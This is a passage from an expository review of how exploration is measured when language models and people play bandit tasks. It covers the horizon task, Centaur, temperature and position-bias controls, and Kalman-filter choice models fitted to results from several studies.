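In another condition, gpt-3.5-turbo did significantly worse than random play when told to pick the machine it had seen less often. A player who follows that rule exactly should do as well as random play on average, as the table above shows, so something else must have added to the loss, perhaps the way the model counted past plays or broke ties. To show directed exploration rather than just following an instruction, the model would have to pick the less-seen machine more often when six choices remain than when one does, under the same instructions.

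One prompt is not enough, because regret varied with the temperature and even more with the wording. The results for GPT-3 and the CogBench models hold for the casino prompt at temperature zero, but may not hold for other prompts or temperatures. Loya and colleagues did not separate equal from unequal games or compare choices of the less-seen option at the two horizons, so their experiment cannot show that any prompt produced directed exploration. Running the two regressions on the first free choice in each of their games would have answered that question.

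### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

The models so far learned to play from general text. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, instead trained a language model, Centaur, on what people do in experiments. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, including the horizon task. They trained the model to predict only the words that recorded a person's response.

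Binz and colleagues then let Centaur play the horizon task by itself, feeding its own choices back into the prompt. It earned 54.12 points on average, against 52.78 for people. They also fitted an information bonus to each simulated run and reported that Centaur used directed exploration to a similar degree as people, a pattern they described as "notably absent" in many contemporary language models.

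Binz and colleagues tested whether Centaur's average reward was within 3 points of the human average of 52.78, and found that it was (p = 0.02). But under the 2014 payouts, a player who picks at random averages 50 points, which is also within that margin, so the result is weak evidence that Centaur and people choose alike.

The information bonus is a better measure because it directly reflects a preference for the less-known machine. Binz and colleagues plotted its distributions for people and Centaur together, but their equivalence test covers only reward. A similar bonus would mean that Centaur favors unfamiliar machines about as much as people do. As the invented player who likes novelty shows, it would not mean that this preference grows when more choices are left.

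Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur independently in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* and found no such growth in exploration. They ran it through the games of all 31 students from the 2014 experiment at a sampling temperature of 1 and counted how often it chose the machine with the higher true average. People choose that machine less often at the start of a long game than in a short one, and more often as the long game goes on. Centaur did not reproduce the effect of the horizon, and its choices did not improve over the game as people's did.

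Both results could be right. If Centaur had a human-like preference for less-known machines that was equally strong at both horizons, the fitted bonus would look human and the horizon effect would be missing. The results could also differ because the two teams used different measures. Namazova and colleagues used the share of optimal choices, which does not separate information seeking from noise. Fitting the information bonus separately for short and long games would show which explanation is correct.

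Centaur is better at predicting people than at playing like them. In Namazova and colleagues' test, it predicted human choices in the horizon task about as well as a standard learning model did. Prediction is easier because the prompt contains the person's real choices up to that point, including any exploration. When Centaur plays, each choice affects what it sees next, and a small tendency to repeat itself can come to dominate its choices. This happened in another bandit task that Namazova and colleagues tried, in which the better machine became the worse one halfway through. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing the same machine long after the switch.

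Even a small model can predict people's choices well. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned fourteen models on Psych-101 and found that one with 0.6 billion parameters could predict the choices of new participants as well as their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. When they blanked out the information about the options and their outcomes in the prompts, the small models lost 75.7% of their gain from fine-tuning, so the models were using the payouts and not just continuing a pattern of letters. But these tests measure how well a model predicts a person's choices, and a model that predicts exploration accurately may still not explore when it makes its own choices.

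Centaur was trained on data from people playing the horizon task, so even if it explores as people do, that would be little evidence of how ordinary language models explore. It would show that a language model can learn the behaviour from examples.

### Newer models

Few horizon-task results exist for models released in 2025 and 2026. GPT-3, the models in CogBench and the three models that Loya and colleagues tested date from 2022 and 2023. Centaur is built on Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024. All of these models answered with a single letter, except in Loya and colleagues' chain-of-thought conditions. Researchers have tested reasoning models mainly on other bandit tasks. These experiments are therefore not evidence that current models fail to explore.

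*NeuReasoner* (2026), a study of how to elicit reasoning from language models, uses CogBench as its main benchmark and runs the horizon task once, for about 100 trials. A run of that length can show whether a model earns more than people, but it is far too short to measure exploration at the human level.

A tester can estimate roughly how many games to run from the standard error of the horizon coefficient, which shrinks with the square root of the number of games. For the invented player who explores both ways, it was 0.24 with 400 unequal games. Reducing it to 0.07, half the small rise that Sadeghiyeh and colleagues found, would take about 4,700 unequal games. That would be a large experiment with humans, but a language model needs only one query of about a hundred words per game, so there is little reason to stop at 50. At temperature zero, every game needs fresh payouts, because repeating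 a prompt returns the same answer.

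## Telling random exploration from sampling noise, habit and label bias

When a language model's choices become noisier, the experimenter may have added the noise by raising the sampling temperature, whereas noise in a person's choices comes from the person.

A model can also choose the machine with the lower observed average without any randomness, for instance because it prefers a certain letter or the machine listed first in the prompt. A tester who only counts these choices will mistake such biases for random exploration.

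### Variance within and between prompts

Suppose a tester sends each prompt many times and codes an answer as 1 if the model picks the lower-average machine and 0 if it picks the other. Let p(x) be the probability of a 1 for prompt x. The variance of all the answers has two parts:

total variance = average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) + variance of p(x)

The first part is the variance across repeats of the same prompt, and the second is the variance between prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of benchmark scores in the same way.

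Suppose a model at temperature zero always names the first-listed machine. If the tester shuffles the order, the worse machine comes first in half of the games, so the model picks it as often as a coin tosser would. But p(x), the probability that it picks the worse machine on prompt x, is 1 for half of the prompts and 0 for the others, so all of the variance in its choices (0.25) is between prompts. For the coin tosser, p(x) is always 0.5, so all of the variance is within prompts.

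Sending every prompt twice is enough to estimate the first part, the variance within prompts. Two answers to the same prompt differ with probability 2p(x)(1 − p(x)), so this variance is half the rate at which the two answers differ.

The table applies this to five invented players in equal games where the two machines' averages differ by 10 points. The fourth column shows how often a player picks a different machine after the tester swaps the order of the two.

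| Player | Picks the lower-average machine | Same prompt twice, choices differ | Order swapped, choices differ | Variance within prompts | Variance between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the first-listed machine | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Noisy, without bias | 20% | 32% | 32% | 0.16 | 0 |
| Misreads the same fifth of games every time | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.16 |
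| Noisy, leans towards the first-listed machine | 34% | 26% | 64% | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The last player responds to reward as the unbiased noisy player does, but adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing the first-listed machine. This makes its answers to the same prompt more consistent on average, but it also picks the machine with the lower average reward more often. Shuffling the order of the machines prevents a position bias from favouring either one overall, but it also makes the bias look like noise.

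Comparing short and long games removes a bias only if the bias affects choices equally in both. A model at temperature zero might follow the payouts when one round remains but sometimes choose the first-listed machine regardless of payouts when six remain. It would then get a negative interaction coefficient, the horizon task's sign of random exploration, even though none of its choices were random. LLaMA-2-70-chat's high score in the tests by Coda-Forno and colleagues probably came from this kind of variance between prompts.

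### What the temperature changes

For one-token answers, doubling the temperature halves the log-odds between two labels. If a model outputs J with probability 0.90 at temperature 1, it outputs J with probability 0.75 at temperature 2 and 0.99 at temperature 0.5.

If a model's log-odds follow the horizon task's regressions, doubling the temperature halves every coefficient in both short and long games. The invented player who explores both ways scored 0.49 for directed exploration and −0.054 for random exploration. At twice the temperature, its scores would be 0.25 and −0.027, so its choices would be noisier but both measures would show less exploration. Its information bonus would stay the same because it is a ratio of two coefficients, and the ratio of its decision noise in long and short equal games would stay at 1.6. These ratios are therefore better than the raw coefficients for comparing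 models run at different temperatures.

Changing the temperature may have little effect. Zhang and colleagues ran their non-reasoning models at low, default and high temperatures and found no systematic change in the fitted exploration parameters.

Temperature can be useful when the experimenter builds it into an algorithm. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), a language model does the sampling step of a method related to Thompson sampling, and raising the temperature in that step made the system explore more like true Thompson sampling. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) got its best results by lowering the temperature during the game. In both cases the experimenters controlled the noise, so the results are not evidence that the model regulates its own exploration.

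Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers batch prompts from different users together, and that the batch can affect how the computer adds up rounded numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that the resulting tiny differences can change the top answer when two scores are nearly equal. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this drift hardly affects token probabilities near 0 or 1 but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Some disagreement between repeated runs at temperature zero is therefore expected in games where the model gives its top options nearly equal probability.

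Some models do not let the user set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports this of GPT-5. A tester can measure such a model's sampling noise only by repeating prompts.

If the provider reveals token probabilities, a tester can read p(x) for a one-token answer from a single query. This doesn't work when the model reasons in writing first, because the reasoning usually ends with a choice of machine, which gives the final letter a probability close to 1. The variation between answers comes from the reasoning, so the tester has to generate the whole answer repeatedly to measure it.

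### Repeating games with people

*Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) uses repeated games to study noise in people's choices. Eighty students played a version of the horizon task in which the same forced choices and payouts came up twice, several minutes apart, without the players knowing. The main analysis covers the 65 students who reliably did better than chance, with about 65 pairs of games each.

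If a player's noise were entirely a fixed reaction to the payouts, she would choose the same machine both times she saw the same payouts. If it were entirely random, her two choices would differ at a rate of 2p(1 − p), where p is her probability of choosing the lower-average machine in games of that kind. The actual rate was between zero and 2p(1 − p) in equal and unequal games and at both horizons. It was higher in long games, so at least some of the extra noise there was not a fixed reaction to the payouts.

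Wang and Wilson then fitted a choice model with two noise terms, one identical in both copies of a game and one drawn separately for each copy. The fixed term accounted for about 14% of the noise variance, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. In simulations, their method underestimated the standard deviation of this term by about a third. If the same bias affected the real data, the fixed term's share would be closer to a quarter.

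The remaining 86% is an upper limit on true randomness, because it includes anything that differed between the two occasions, such as where the player was looking. Both kinds of noise rose with the horizon by about the same proportion. Wang and Wilson note that this would happen if people gave reward less weight in long games.

When Luo and colleagues pooled their 1,392 players, an ordinary logistic model predicted choices about as well as their neural networks did, with 80.7% correct in short games and 73.2% in long ones. The more flexible networks therefore did not reveal patterns that closed this gap in accuracy.

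The gap remained with only each person's first game, where the networks predicted 83% of choices in short games and 75% in long ones, so practice did not cause it. It also remained when the networks received information from earlier games. Within long games, choices became more predictable towards the end, as expected if people explore less when fewer choices remain.

These results are consistent with a random component in human exploration but do not prove one. Luo and colleagues had no data on gaze, movement or attention, any of which might explain choices that look random.

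This difficulty mostly disappears with language models, because each query starts afresh and the tester controls everything in the prompt. If answers to identical prompts differ, the cause is the sampling or the server's arithmetic. The tester must still check whether the model, at a fixed temperature, spreads its probability more evenly between the machines when more choices remain. Such a shift would be the closest equivalent to human random exploration.

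### Three models that rarely switch

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 on a game about finding gold on Planet X or Planet Y. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds in every condition and gave single-token answers. Both planets paid with probability 0.25 in one version of the game, while X paid with probability 0.75 and Y with 0.25 in the other.

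They used four decoding settings, which combine temperature with top-p, a limit that restricts sampling to the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities reach a given total:

- Strict: temperature 0, top-p 0.5
- Moderate: temperature 1, top-p 0.5
- Default-like: temperature 1, top-p 1
- Exploratory: temperature 2, top-p 1

The table gives the main results at the strict setting.

| Measure | DeepSeek | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5 |
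|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs: switches after a loss | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| Equal payoffs: games with at least 80% of choices on one planet | 97% | 90% | 95% |
| Unequal payoffs: switches after a loss | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| Unequal payoffs: choices of the better planet | 95% | 96% | 98% |

Wang and colleagues call the second measure the stubbornness rate. They conclude that the models' rigidity holds across sampling settings, but only the last two of the four settings test the effect of sampling noise. The moderate setting uses a top-p of 0.5. When a model has only two possible answers, the likelier one has a probability of at least 0.5, so this top-p normally removes the other and makes the moderate setting as deterministic as the strict one.

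Averages over many games don't show how rigid the choices were within each game. With equal payoffs, DeepSeek at the moderate setting chose each planet 50% of the time on average, as it would if it chose at random. But the standard deviation of that share across games was 0.45, close to the 0.5 that would result if it had chosen only one planet in each game. People in an earlier experiment also split their choices about evenly, but with a standard deviation of only 0.18. When the variance split is applied to games instead of prompts, about 81% of the variance in DeepSeek's choices lies between games, compared with 13% for people.

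A higher temperature made the models only slightly more likely to leave a planet that had just rewarded them. At the exploratory setting with equal payoffs, DeepSeek left in 9% of cases and Gemini in 13%. By the halving rule, a switching rate of 9% at temperature 2 corresponds to about 1% at temperature 1.

Sticking to one planet doesn't reduce earnings when both pay equally, and all three models earned about 25 payouts per 100 rounds, as any player would. A greedy player that values untried planets at zero would switch just as rarely, because it never leaves the first planet that pays. A player that doesn't know the payoffs are equal has good reason to check, so the result is evidence of little exploration, but it can't show that the lack of exploration does any harm.

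In the unequal game, sticking to the wrong planet loses a lot of reward. But X is the better planet, the prompt names it first, and the models nearly always start with it. A bias towards X therefore produces the same choices as good learning. Making Y the better planet in half of the games would have distinguished this bias from learning.

Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model to explain the rigidity. After each round, the model moves the value of the chosen planet a fraction of the way towards the latest result. This fraction is the learning rate. A softmax rule then turns the values into choices. The fitted learning rates were low, from 0.09 to 0.22 with equal payoffs and from 0.17 to 0.33 with unequal ones. The softmax's inverse temperature was above 4.98 in all but one condition, just under the fit's upper limit of 5.

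Wang and colleagues first say that this ceiling reflects deterministic choice rather than a distortion caused by the limit, but later they leave open whether the learning model is wrong. The limit appears to distort the fit. Their reward totals suggest they coded payouts as 0 and 1. On that scale, a player with an inverse temperature of 5 who values one planet at 0.25 and the other at 0 picks the better one only 78% of the time. With equal payoffs at the strict setting, the language models chose the same planet again after at least 91% of losses.

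The fitted player is therefore too noisy, and a low learning rate may partly compensate by keeping a planet's estimated value high after losses. Perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of its reward, could also explain the lack of switching, but the learning model has no parameter for it. The low learning rates are therefore only weak evidence that these language models learn slowly.

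The one exception to the ceiling was Gemini at the exploratory setting with unequal payoffs. Its inverse temperature fell to 0.93, its choices of the better planet fell to 65%, and its total reward fell from 74 at the strict setting to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in reward to invalid answers, which made up about 2% of outputs. They coded these as failures with no reward.

But 2% of answers cannot account for a loss of 24 points. Choosing the better planet 65% of the time would lower the expected total to 57.5. A total of 50 would require between 13% and 30% of answers to be invalid, depending on whether the 65% refers to valid answers or to all rounds. So it is unclear how much of Gemini's apparent exploration was choice and how much was faulty output.

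### Controls

Repeating identical prompts is the first control, because it rules out fixed reactions to the prompt as the source of the noise. Two repeats of many prompts are enough to estimate the average disagreement. A tester who wants to know which prompts produce the disagreement needs more repeats and must allow for chance. With ten repeats per prompt, an agent that picks between two options with equal probability will appear to have a variance of 0.025 between prompts in how often it picks a given option, even though the true variance is zero.

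Swapping the order and the labels rules out position and label bias. Such biases can be large in other tasks. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that four language models judging pairs of summaries picked the same position in both orders in 24% to 53% of forced choices, depending partly on the model.

The direction of position bias is hard to predict. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which models chose between a human-written text and a model-written one. Across 27 runs, the models chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, and in the median run position decided 40% of the items.

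A tester needs separate swaps to distinguish order bias from label bias. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models choosing from long lists favoured early positions even when the options were numbered in reverse, so the bias depended more on position than on number. In the horizon task, the tester can swap the letters J and F throughout a prompt and, separately, reverse the list of payouts. Reversing the list also helps detect a player who looks only at each machine's latest payout.

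Neither swap removes a preference like GPT-3's for the machine that appears more often in the prompt, because that machine still appears three times.

Researchers need to record the order of the options as well as shuffle it. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) reports that a model playing a card-deck gambling game strongly favoured certain decks in the first round, and that shuffling reduced this bias but did not remove it. Żatuchin recommends recording the position in every trial so that the analysis can model its effect. In the horizon task's regressions, this means adding one term for position and one for label.

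Meaningful labels can bias an agent's choices more than letters do. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, used three arms that always paid 75, 50 and 25 points. They scaled regret so that 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 always choosing the worst. With random strings such as "f4tjo5" as labels, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.16, about the same as the UCB rule. When the best arm was labelled "Highest" and the worst "Lowest", the model's regret was 0.00, and swapping these two labels raised it to 0.79. Each figure comes from only ten games, but the difference is very large. A tester should use meaningless labels and draw new ones for each game.

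A tester can give a language model the same prompt twice, changing only the stated horizon from one remaining round to six. Differences in payouts then can't explain a difference in the model's choices. In human experiments, short and long games match only on average. Using the same prompt also makes the comparison more sensitive, because much of the variance between prompts cancels out. Any small edit might affect the answers, so the tester should also change an irrelevant number, such as the casino's street address, and check that this has a smaller effect.

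Invalid answers should be counted separately because they are neither exploration nor exploitation. They become more common at high temperatures. A token that is 10,000 times less likely than the top one at temperature 1 is only 100 times less likely at temperature 2, and a model has many thousands of unlikely tokens. Dropping invalid answers can also bias the results. In three runs of one condition that Żatuchin examined, invalid answers rose from 22 to 94 to 142, and the share of valid choices for the model-written text rose from 54% to 66% to 70%. A report should therefore give the rate of invalid answers for each horizon and temperature.

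The last control is to disguise the game. Bandit problems are common in textbooks, so a model that recognises one may follow a memorised strategy. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how much recognition can matter in a different experiment, the Asch conformity test, in which a group unanimously gives a wrong answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented the test as a routine task. When the prompt named the experiment, the model followed the group in 83% of trials, or 39% if invented symbols replaced the original lines. Two Llama models hardly conformed in any of these versions.

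The same problem may affect bandit games. Austin and colleagues found that OLMo-3.1-32B hardly explored unless the prompt told it that the task was a multi-armed bandit. To disguise the horizon task, a tester can keep the numbers but replace the machines with, for example, two suppliers with meaningless names, and avoid words such as "casino" and "explore".

If the model still explores when the task is disguised, it is less likely to be following a recipe triggered by familiar wording, though nobody can be sure what its training data contained. A model that applies a learned rule under every disguise shows directed exploration, because the definition does not depend on where the rule came from.

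Testers should score the model's choices, not its stated strategy. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a case in which Gemma2 27B was told to follow UCB. The model wrote out the formula and correctly gave the untried buttons an infinite value, but then pressed a green button it had already tried.

Together, these controls require many short queries. With 500 sets of payouts, two orders, two label assignments, two horizons and ten repeats, one version of the story takes 40,000 queries. If the provider reveals token probabilities and the model answers in one token, the repeats are unnecessary and 4,000 queries are enough.

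## Fitting choice models to longer bandit games

Most bandit games that researchers give to language models lack the forced choices that the horizon task uses to separate reward from uncertainty. The analyst therefore has to separate the two statistically.

Measuring exploration in longer bandit games takes two models. A learning model calculates what the player could have known about each arm in each round. A choice model then estimates how strongly uncertainty affected the choices after accounting for expected reward. An error in either model can change the measured exploration.

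### Tracking estimates and uncertainty

The usual learning model is the Kalman filter. For each arm it keeps an estimate Q of the average payoff and an uncertainty σ, the standard deviation around that estimate. After the player picks an arm and receives a payout r, the filter updates that arm in three steps:

κ = σ² / (σ² + s²)

new Q = Q + κ(r − Q)

new σ² = (1 − κ)σ²

Here s² is the variance of single payouts around the arm's average. The gain κ is the fraction of the surprise, r − Q, that the player adds to the old estimate. It is large when the player knows little about the arm and shrinks as evidence builds up.

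If every arm starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 100, s² is 10, and arm 1 gives 12 points, the gain is 100/110 = 0.909 and the new estimate for arm 1 is 0.909 × 12 = 10.9. Its variance falls to 0.091 × 100 = 9.1, an uncertainty of 3.0 points. Arm 2 has not been tried, so its estimate stays at 0 and its uncertainty at 10. A second reward from arm 1 would lower its uncertainty only from 3.0 to 2.2, so the first observation of an arm reduces uncertainty far more than any later one.

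If the arms' averages drift over time, the filter needs another step between rounds, which applies to every arm:

Q → λQ + (1 − λ)θ

σ² → λ²σ² + d²

θ is the level to which averages tend to return, λ (slightly below 1) sets how slowly they do so, and d² is the variance of each random step. An arm that the player leaves alone now becomes less certain every round, and its estimate creeps back towards θ.

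The analyst runs the filter on the recorded payouts, but the player may not have learned in the same way, and this can affect the results. Guo and Yu (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World*, reanalysed a three-armed game that 21 people had played, with forced choices followed by one to six free ones. The average payouts never changed within a game, and the players had been told so, but a learning model that assumed drifting payouts predicted their choices better than one that assumed fixed payouts. The drifting-payout model also estimated a much larger uncertainty bonus and attributed more than half of the players' first free choices in unequal games to uncertainty. With a poorer learning model, the analysis counts some choices that a player makes in order to learn as noise.

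### The softmax and probit models

The softmax rule from the first section needs two additions to describe exploration in these games:

P(k) = exp(β(Qₖ + φσₖ + ρLₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(β(Qⱼ + φσⱼ + ρLⱼ))

β is the inverse temperature. The bonus weight φ is the number of points the player adds to an arm's value for each point of uncertainty, so φσₖ is the information bonus. A positive φ indicates directed exploration and a negative one an avoidance of unfamiliar arms. Lₖ is 1 if the player chose arm k in the previous round and 0 otherwise, and ρ measures perseveration in points.

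Leaving out perseveration can distort the bonus weight φ. Players usually know the arm they have just chosen better than most others, so repeating a choice out of habit can look like avoiding uncertainty. Zhang's *Online Appendix for "Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans"* reports that, in a drifting game with four arms, people's fitted φ was 0.16 without the perseveration term and 0.88 with it.

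The psychologist Samuel Gershman proposed another model in 2018, for games with two arms:

P(arm 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

V is the value difference Q₁ − Q₂, RU is the relative uncertainty σ₁ − σ₂, and TU is the total uncertainty √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%. Models of this form are called probit models.

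A positive w₂ means the player favours the less certain arm, which is directed exploration. The third term makes choices follow value less closely when both arms are uncertain, as in Thompson sampling. Tomov and colleagues explain that the formula is an exact hybrid of familiar rules. When w₃ is zero, the formula is a noisy version of UCB, and when w₂ and w₃ are both zero, it is ordinary value-based choice with constant noise. A Thompson sampler whose beliefs match the filter's has w₁ = w₂ = 0 and w₃ = 1.

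Researchers call the third weight, w₃, the random exploration weight, but at any given level of uncertainty a higher w₃ makes choices less random, because it multiplies the value difference. It measures how strongly the noise depends on uncertainty, and the total amount of noise also depends on w₁.

The model also does not extend cleanly to more than two arms. With two arms, Thompson sampling is always more likely to pick the one with the higher estimate, but *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* points out that this need not hold with three or more. Suppose two arms are known to average exactly 50 points, and a third has an estimate of 49 with an uncertainty of 10. Thompson sampling picks the third arm 46% of the time and each of the others 27% of the time. It picks the most uncertain arm most often even though that arm has the lowest estimate,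 which makes random exploration harder to distinguish from directed exploration.

### One choice worked through

Zhang and colleagues fitted these models to the choices of people and language models in a 2025 preprint, since published in a journal. Their estimates show how the weights affect choices in the example above, where arm 1 has given one reward of 12 and arm 2 is untried.

The value difference is 10.9 − 0 = 10.9. The relative uncertainty is 3.0 − 10 = −7.0, which is negative because more is known about arm 1. The total uncertainty is √(9.1 + 100) = 10.4, so V/TU is 1.04. The table shows the rounded results of multiplying these values by the average weights for people and for two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answering without reasoning and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

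| Step | People | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights w₁, w₂, w₃ | 0.025, 0.140, 0.877 | 0.162, −0.028, −0.181 | 0.006, 0.660, 1.952 |
| w₁ × V | 0.27 | 1.77 | 0.07 |
| w₂ × RU | −0.98 | 0.20 | −4.61 |
| w₃ × V/TU | 0.92 | −0.19 | 2.04 |
| Sum | 0.21 | 1.77 | −2.51 |
| Chance of repeating arm 1 | 58% | 96% | 0.6% |

GPT-4o-mini almost always stays with the arm that has just given a reward, while DeepSeek-R1 almost always switches, because the weight on relative uncertainty is large enough to override the other terms in its choice model.

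The 58% applies to a player with average weights, and few people are close to it. Zhang also estimated how much the weights vary between people. If the weights vary independently, a player whose sum is one standard deviation above average repeats arm 1 about 97% of the time, and a player whose sum is one standard deviation below average repeats it about 7% of the time.

For people, the softmax model gives an 88% chance of repeating arm 1, compared with 58% in the probit model. With the values fitted to people (β = 0.436, φ = 1.08, ρ = 1.08), arm 1 is worth 10.9 + 3.2 + 1.1 = 15.2 points and arm 2 is worth 10.8, a difference of 4.5 points. For the two language models, the softmax results are 94% and 0.3%, close to the probit results.

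Yet the two models predict people's choices about equally well overall. When Zhang and colleagues predicted each player's choices from the other players' data, both models gave the actual choice a probability of about 72% on average (a geometric mean). Overall fit is therefore a poor guide to whether a model describes a particular kind of choice correctly. A tester can check this kind directly by counting how often players switch in the second round after a first payout of about 12.

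### Two games, with and without reasoning

The first of Zhang and colleagues' two games has two machines and lasts ten rounds. Payouts can be negative, and each machine's average payout stays fixed within a game. The human data come from Gershman's 2018 study, in which 45 people each played 20 games.

The second game, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2006, has four machines whose average payouts drift independently for 300 rounds. A machine that was poor early on may be the best one a hundred rounds later, so a player has to keep checking. The comparison data come from 31 men, mostly university students, who had played the game in a drug study. Zhang and colleagues used only the placebo sessions.

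The language models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. To vary reasoning, Zhang and colleagues told the three ordinary chat models either to think out loud or to answer with just a number, and they changed the amount of thinking in o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran the main experiments between March and August 2025, so the models are now old.

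Two details of the prompts affect the comparison with people. Both prompts told the model that it was "a real human agent", so a model might have been imitating human play instead of trying to earn points. The prompt for the drifting game said only that the machines gave uncertain rewards, not that the payouts would drift.

The table gives the bonus weight φ from the full softmax model and the total regret per ten-round game and over the 300 drifting rounds. Arrows run from less reasoning to more.

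| Player | φ, ten rounds | Regret, ten rounds | φ, drifting | Regret, drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.26 → 0.11 | 13.5 → 12.7 | −8.0 → −10.5 | 3,599 → 2,473 |
| o3-mini | 1.20 → 2.56 | 11.9 → 14.1 | −6.6 → −4.2 | 3,064 → 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.11 → 1.67 | 11.0 → 15.7 | −6.1 → −2.8 | 3,686 → 1,504 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 → 1.10 | 19.7 → 15.7 | −4.2 → −2.9 | 2,551 → 1,551 |
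| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 → 2.55 | 10.9 → 16.6 | −4.4 → −3.5 | 3,089 → 1,678 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.61 | 14.0 | −2.5 | 1,532 |
| People | 1.08 | 11.3 | 0.88 | 1,509 |
| UCB | 1.40 | 14.7 | −10.0 | 2,308 |

In the ten-round game, more reasoning raised the bonus weight in all five comparisons. The weight reached or exceeded the human level in four of them but stayed near zero for GPT-4o-mini. The choice models' predictions also support this result, regardless of the exact size of φ. For DeepSeek-R1, adding the uncertainty term to a plain softmax raised the average probability it assigned to the actual choice from 70% to 77%. For GPT-4o-mini without reasoning, adding the term made almost no difference.

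### Why more exploration cost points

Regret in the ten-round game rose with reasoning in three of the five comparisons, most of all for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two machines' averages are drawn from a distribution with a variance of 100, so they differ by 11.3 points on average. A player who always tries both machines must play the worse one at least once, and so loses at least 11.3 points per game on average, however well she plays afterwards.

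People lost 11.3 points in total. They must also have made some later mistakes, so they probably left the second machine untried in some games, and so did DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash without reasoning.

Skipping the second machine can be the right decision. After a first payout of 12, the untried machine has only a 15% chance of being the better one. Trying it loses 10.9 points on average in that round. The information gained is worth about 0.6 points in each of the eight rounds that follow, or 4.8 in all, so the trial loses about 6 points overall. Under this simple calculation, trying the second machine is worthwhile only if the first payout was below about 9.

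A player can work this out only if she knows how the averages are distributed, and the prompt does not give the distribution. DeepSeek-R1's habit of testing the second machine is reasonable for a player who knows nothing about the range of payouts. But the rise in directed exploration did not improve play by the game's own measure.

Reasoning also made some models less noisy, which has the opposite effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an inverse temperature of 0.15 without thinking and 0.45 with it, close to the human 0.44. Its regret fell even though its bonus weight rose, presumably because it had made so many mistakes without thinking.

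The fitted bonus weight in this game depends heavily on when a player first tries the second machine. An untried machine has an uncertainty of 10 and a machine tried once has 3.0, a gap of 7 points. Once the player has tried both, the gap cannot exceed 2 points within ten rounds. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest bonus weight of any player and also picked the best-looking machine in 94% of rounds, against 89% for people. A player who tests each machine once and then exploits would produce much the same pattern. That strategy still counts as directed exploration, but it is simpler than weighing uncertainty throughout a game.

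### The negative bonus in the drifting game

In the drifting game, more reasoning cut regret by 31% to 59%. DeepSeek-R1 and both Gemini models with reasoning came close to the human total. But every language model still had a negative bonus weight, while the human average was positive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models struggled to match human adaptability, "particularly in effective directed exploration".

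The negative values do not prove that the models never seek information. The same fit gives UCB a bonus weight of −10.0, lower than that of any language model except GPT-4o-mini with reasoning, even though UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty in every round. If the fitted weight measured the presence of directed exploration, UCB's weight would be positive.

The cause is that UCB and the filter measure uncertainty differently. In Zhang and colleagues' version, UCB picks the machine with the highest value of

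average payout + SD × √(2 log f(t) / n), with f(t) = 1 + t (log t)²

where t is the round, n is the number of times UCB has played the machine and SD is the standard deviation of that machine's payouts so far. For a machine with only one payout, they set SD to 2. This bonus depends mainly on the count. A machine that UCB has played fifty times counts as well known even if the last of those plays was two hundred rounds ago.

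In the filter, by contrast, uncertainty depends on how recently the player has tried the machine. In Daw and colleagues' game, the standard deviation is 4 points for single payouts and 2.8 for each step of the drift, λ is 0.9836 and θ is 50. With these values, the uncertainty of a machine played every round settles at about 3.9 points. If the player then stops playing it, its uncertainty rises to 11 after 20 rounds and eventually approaches 15.5.

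Suppose UCB tries a machine once at the start and receives 40 points, while another machine keeps averaging 60. By round 300, the bonus for the first machine has grown to only 8.6 points. Its total of 48.6 is still below 60, so UCB never goes back. Meanwhile, the filter's estimate for that machine has risen back to nearly 50, with an uncertainty of more than 15, so the machine looks worth trying again. Every round in which UCB passes it over looks like a decision to avoid uncertainty, and after hundreds of such rounds the fitted weight is strongly negative.

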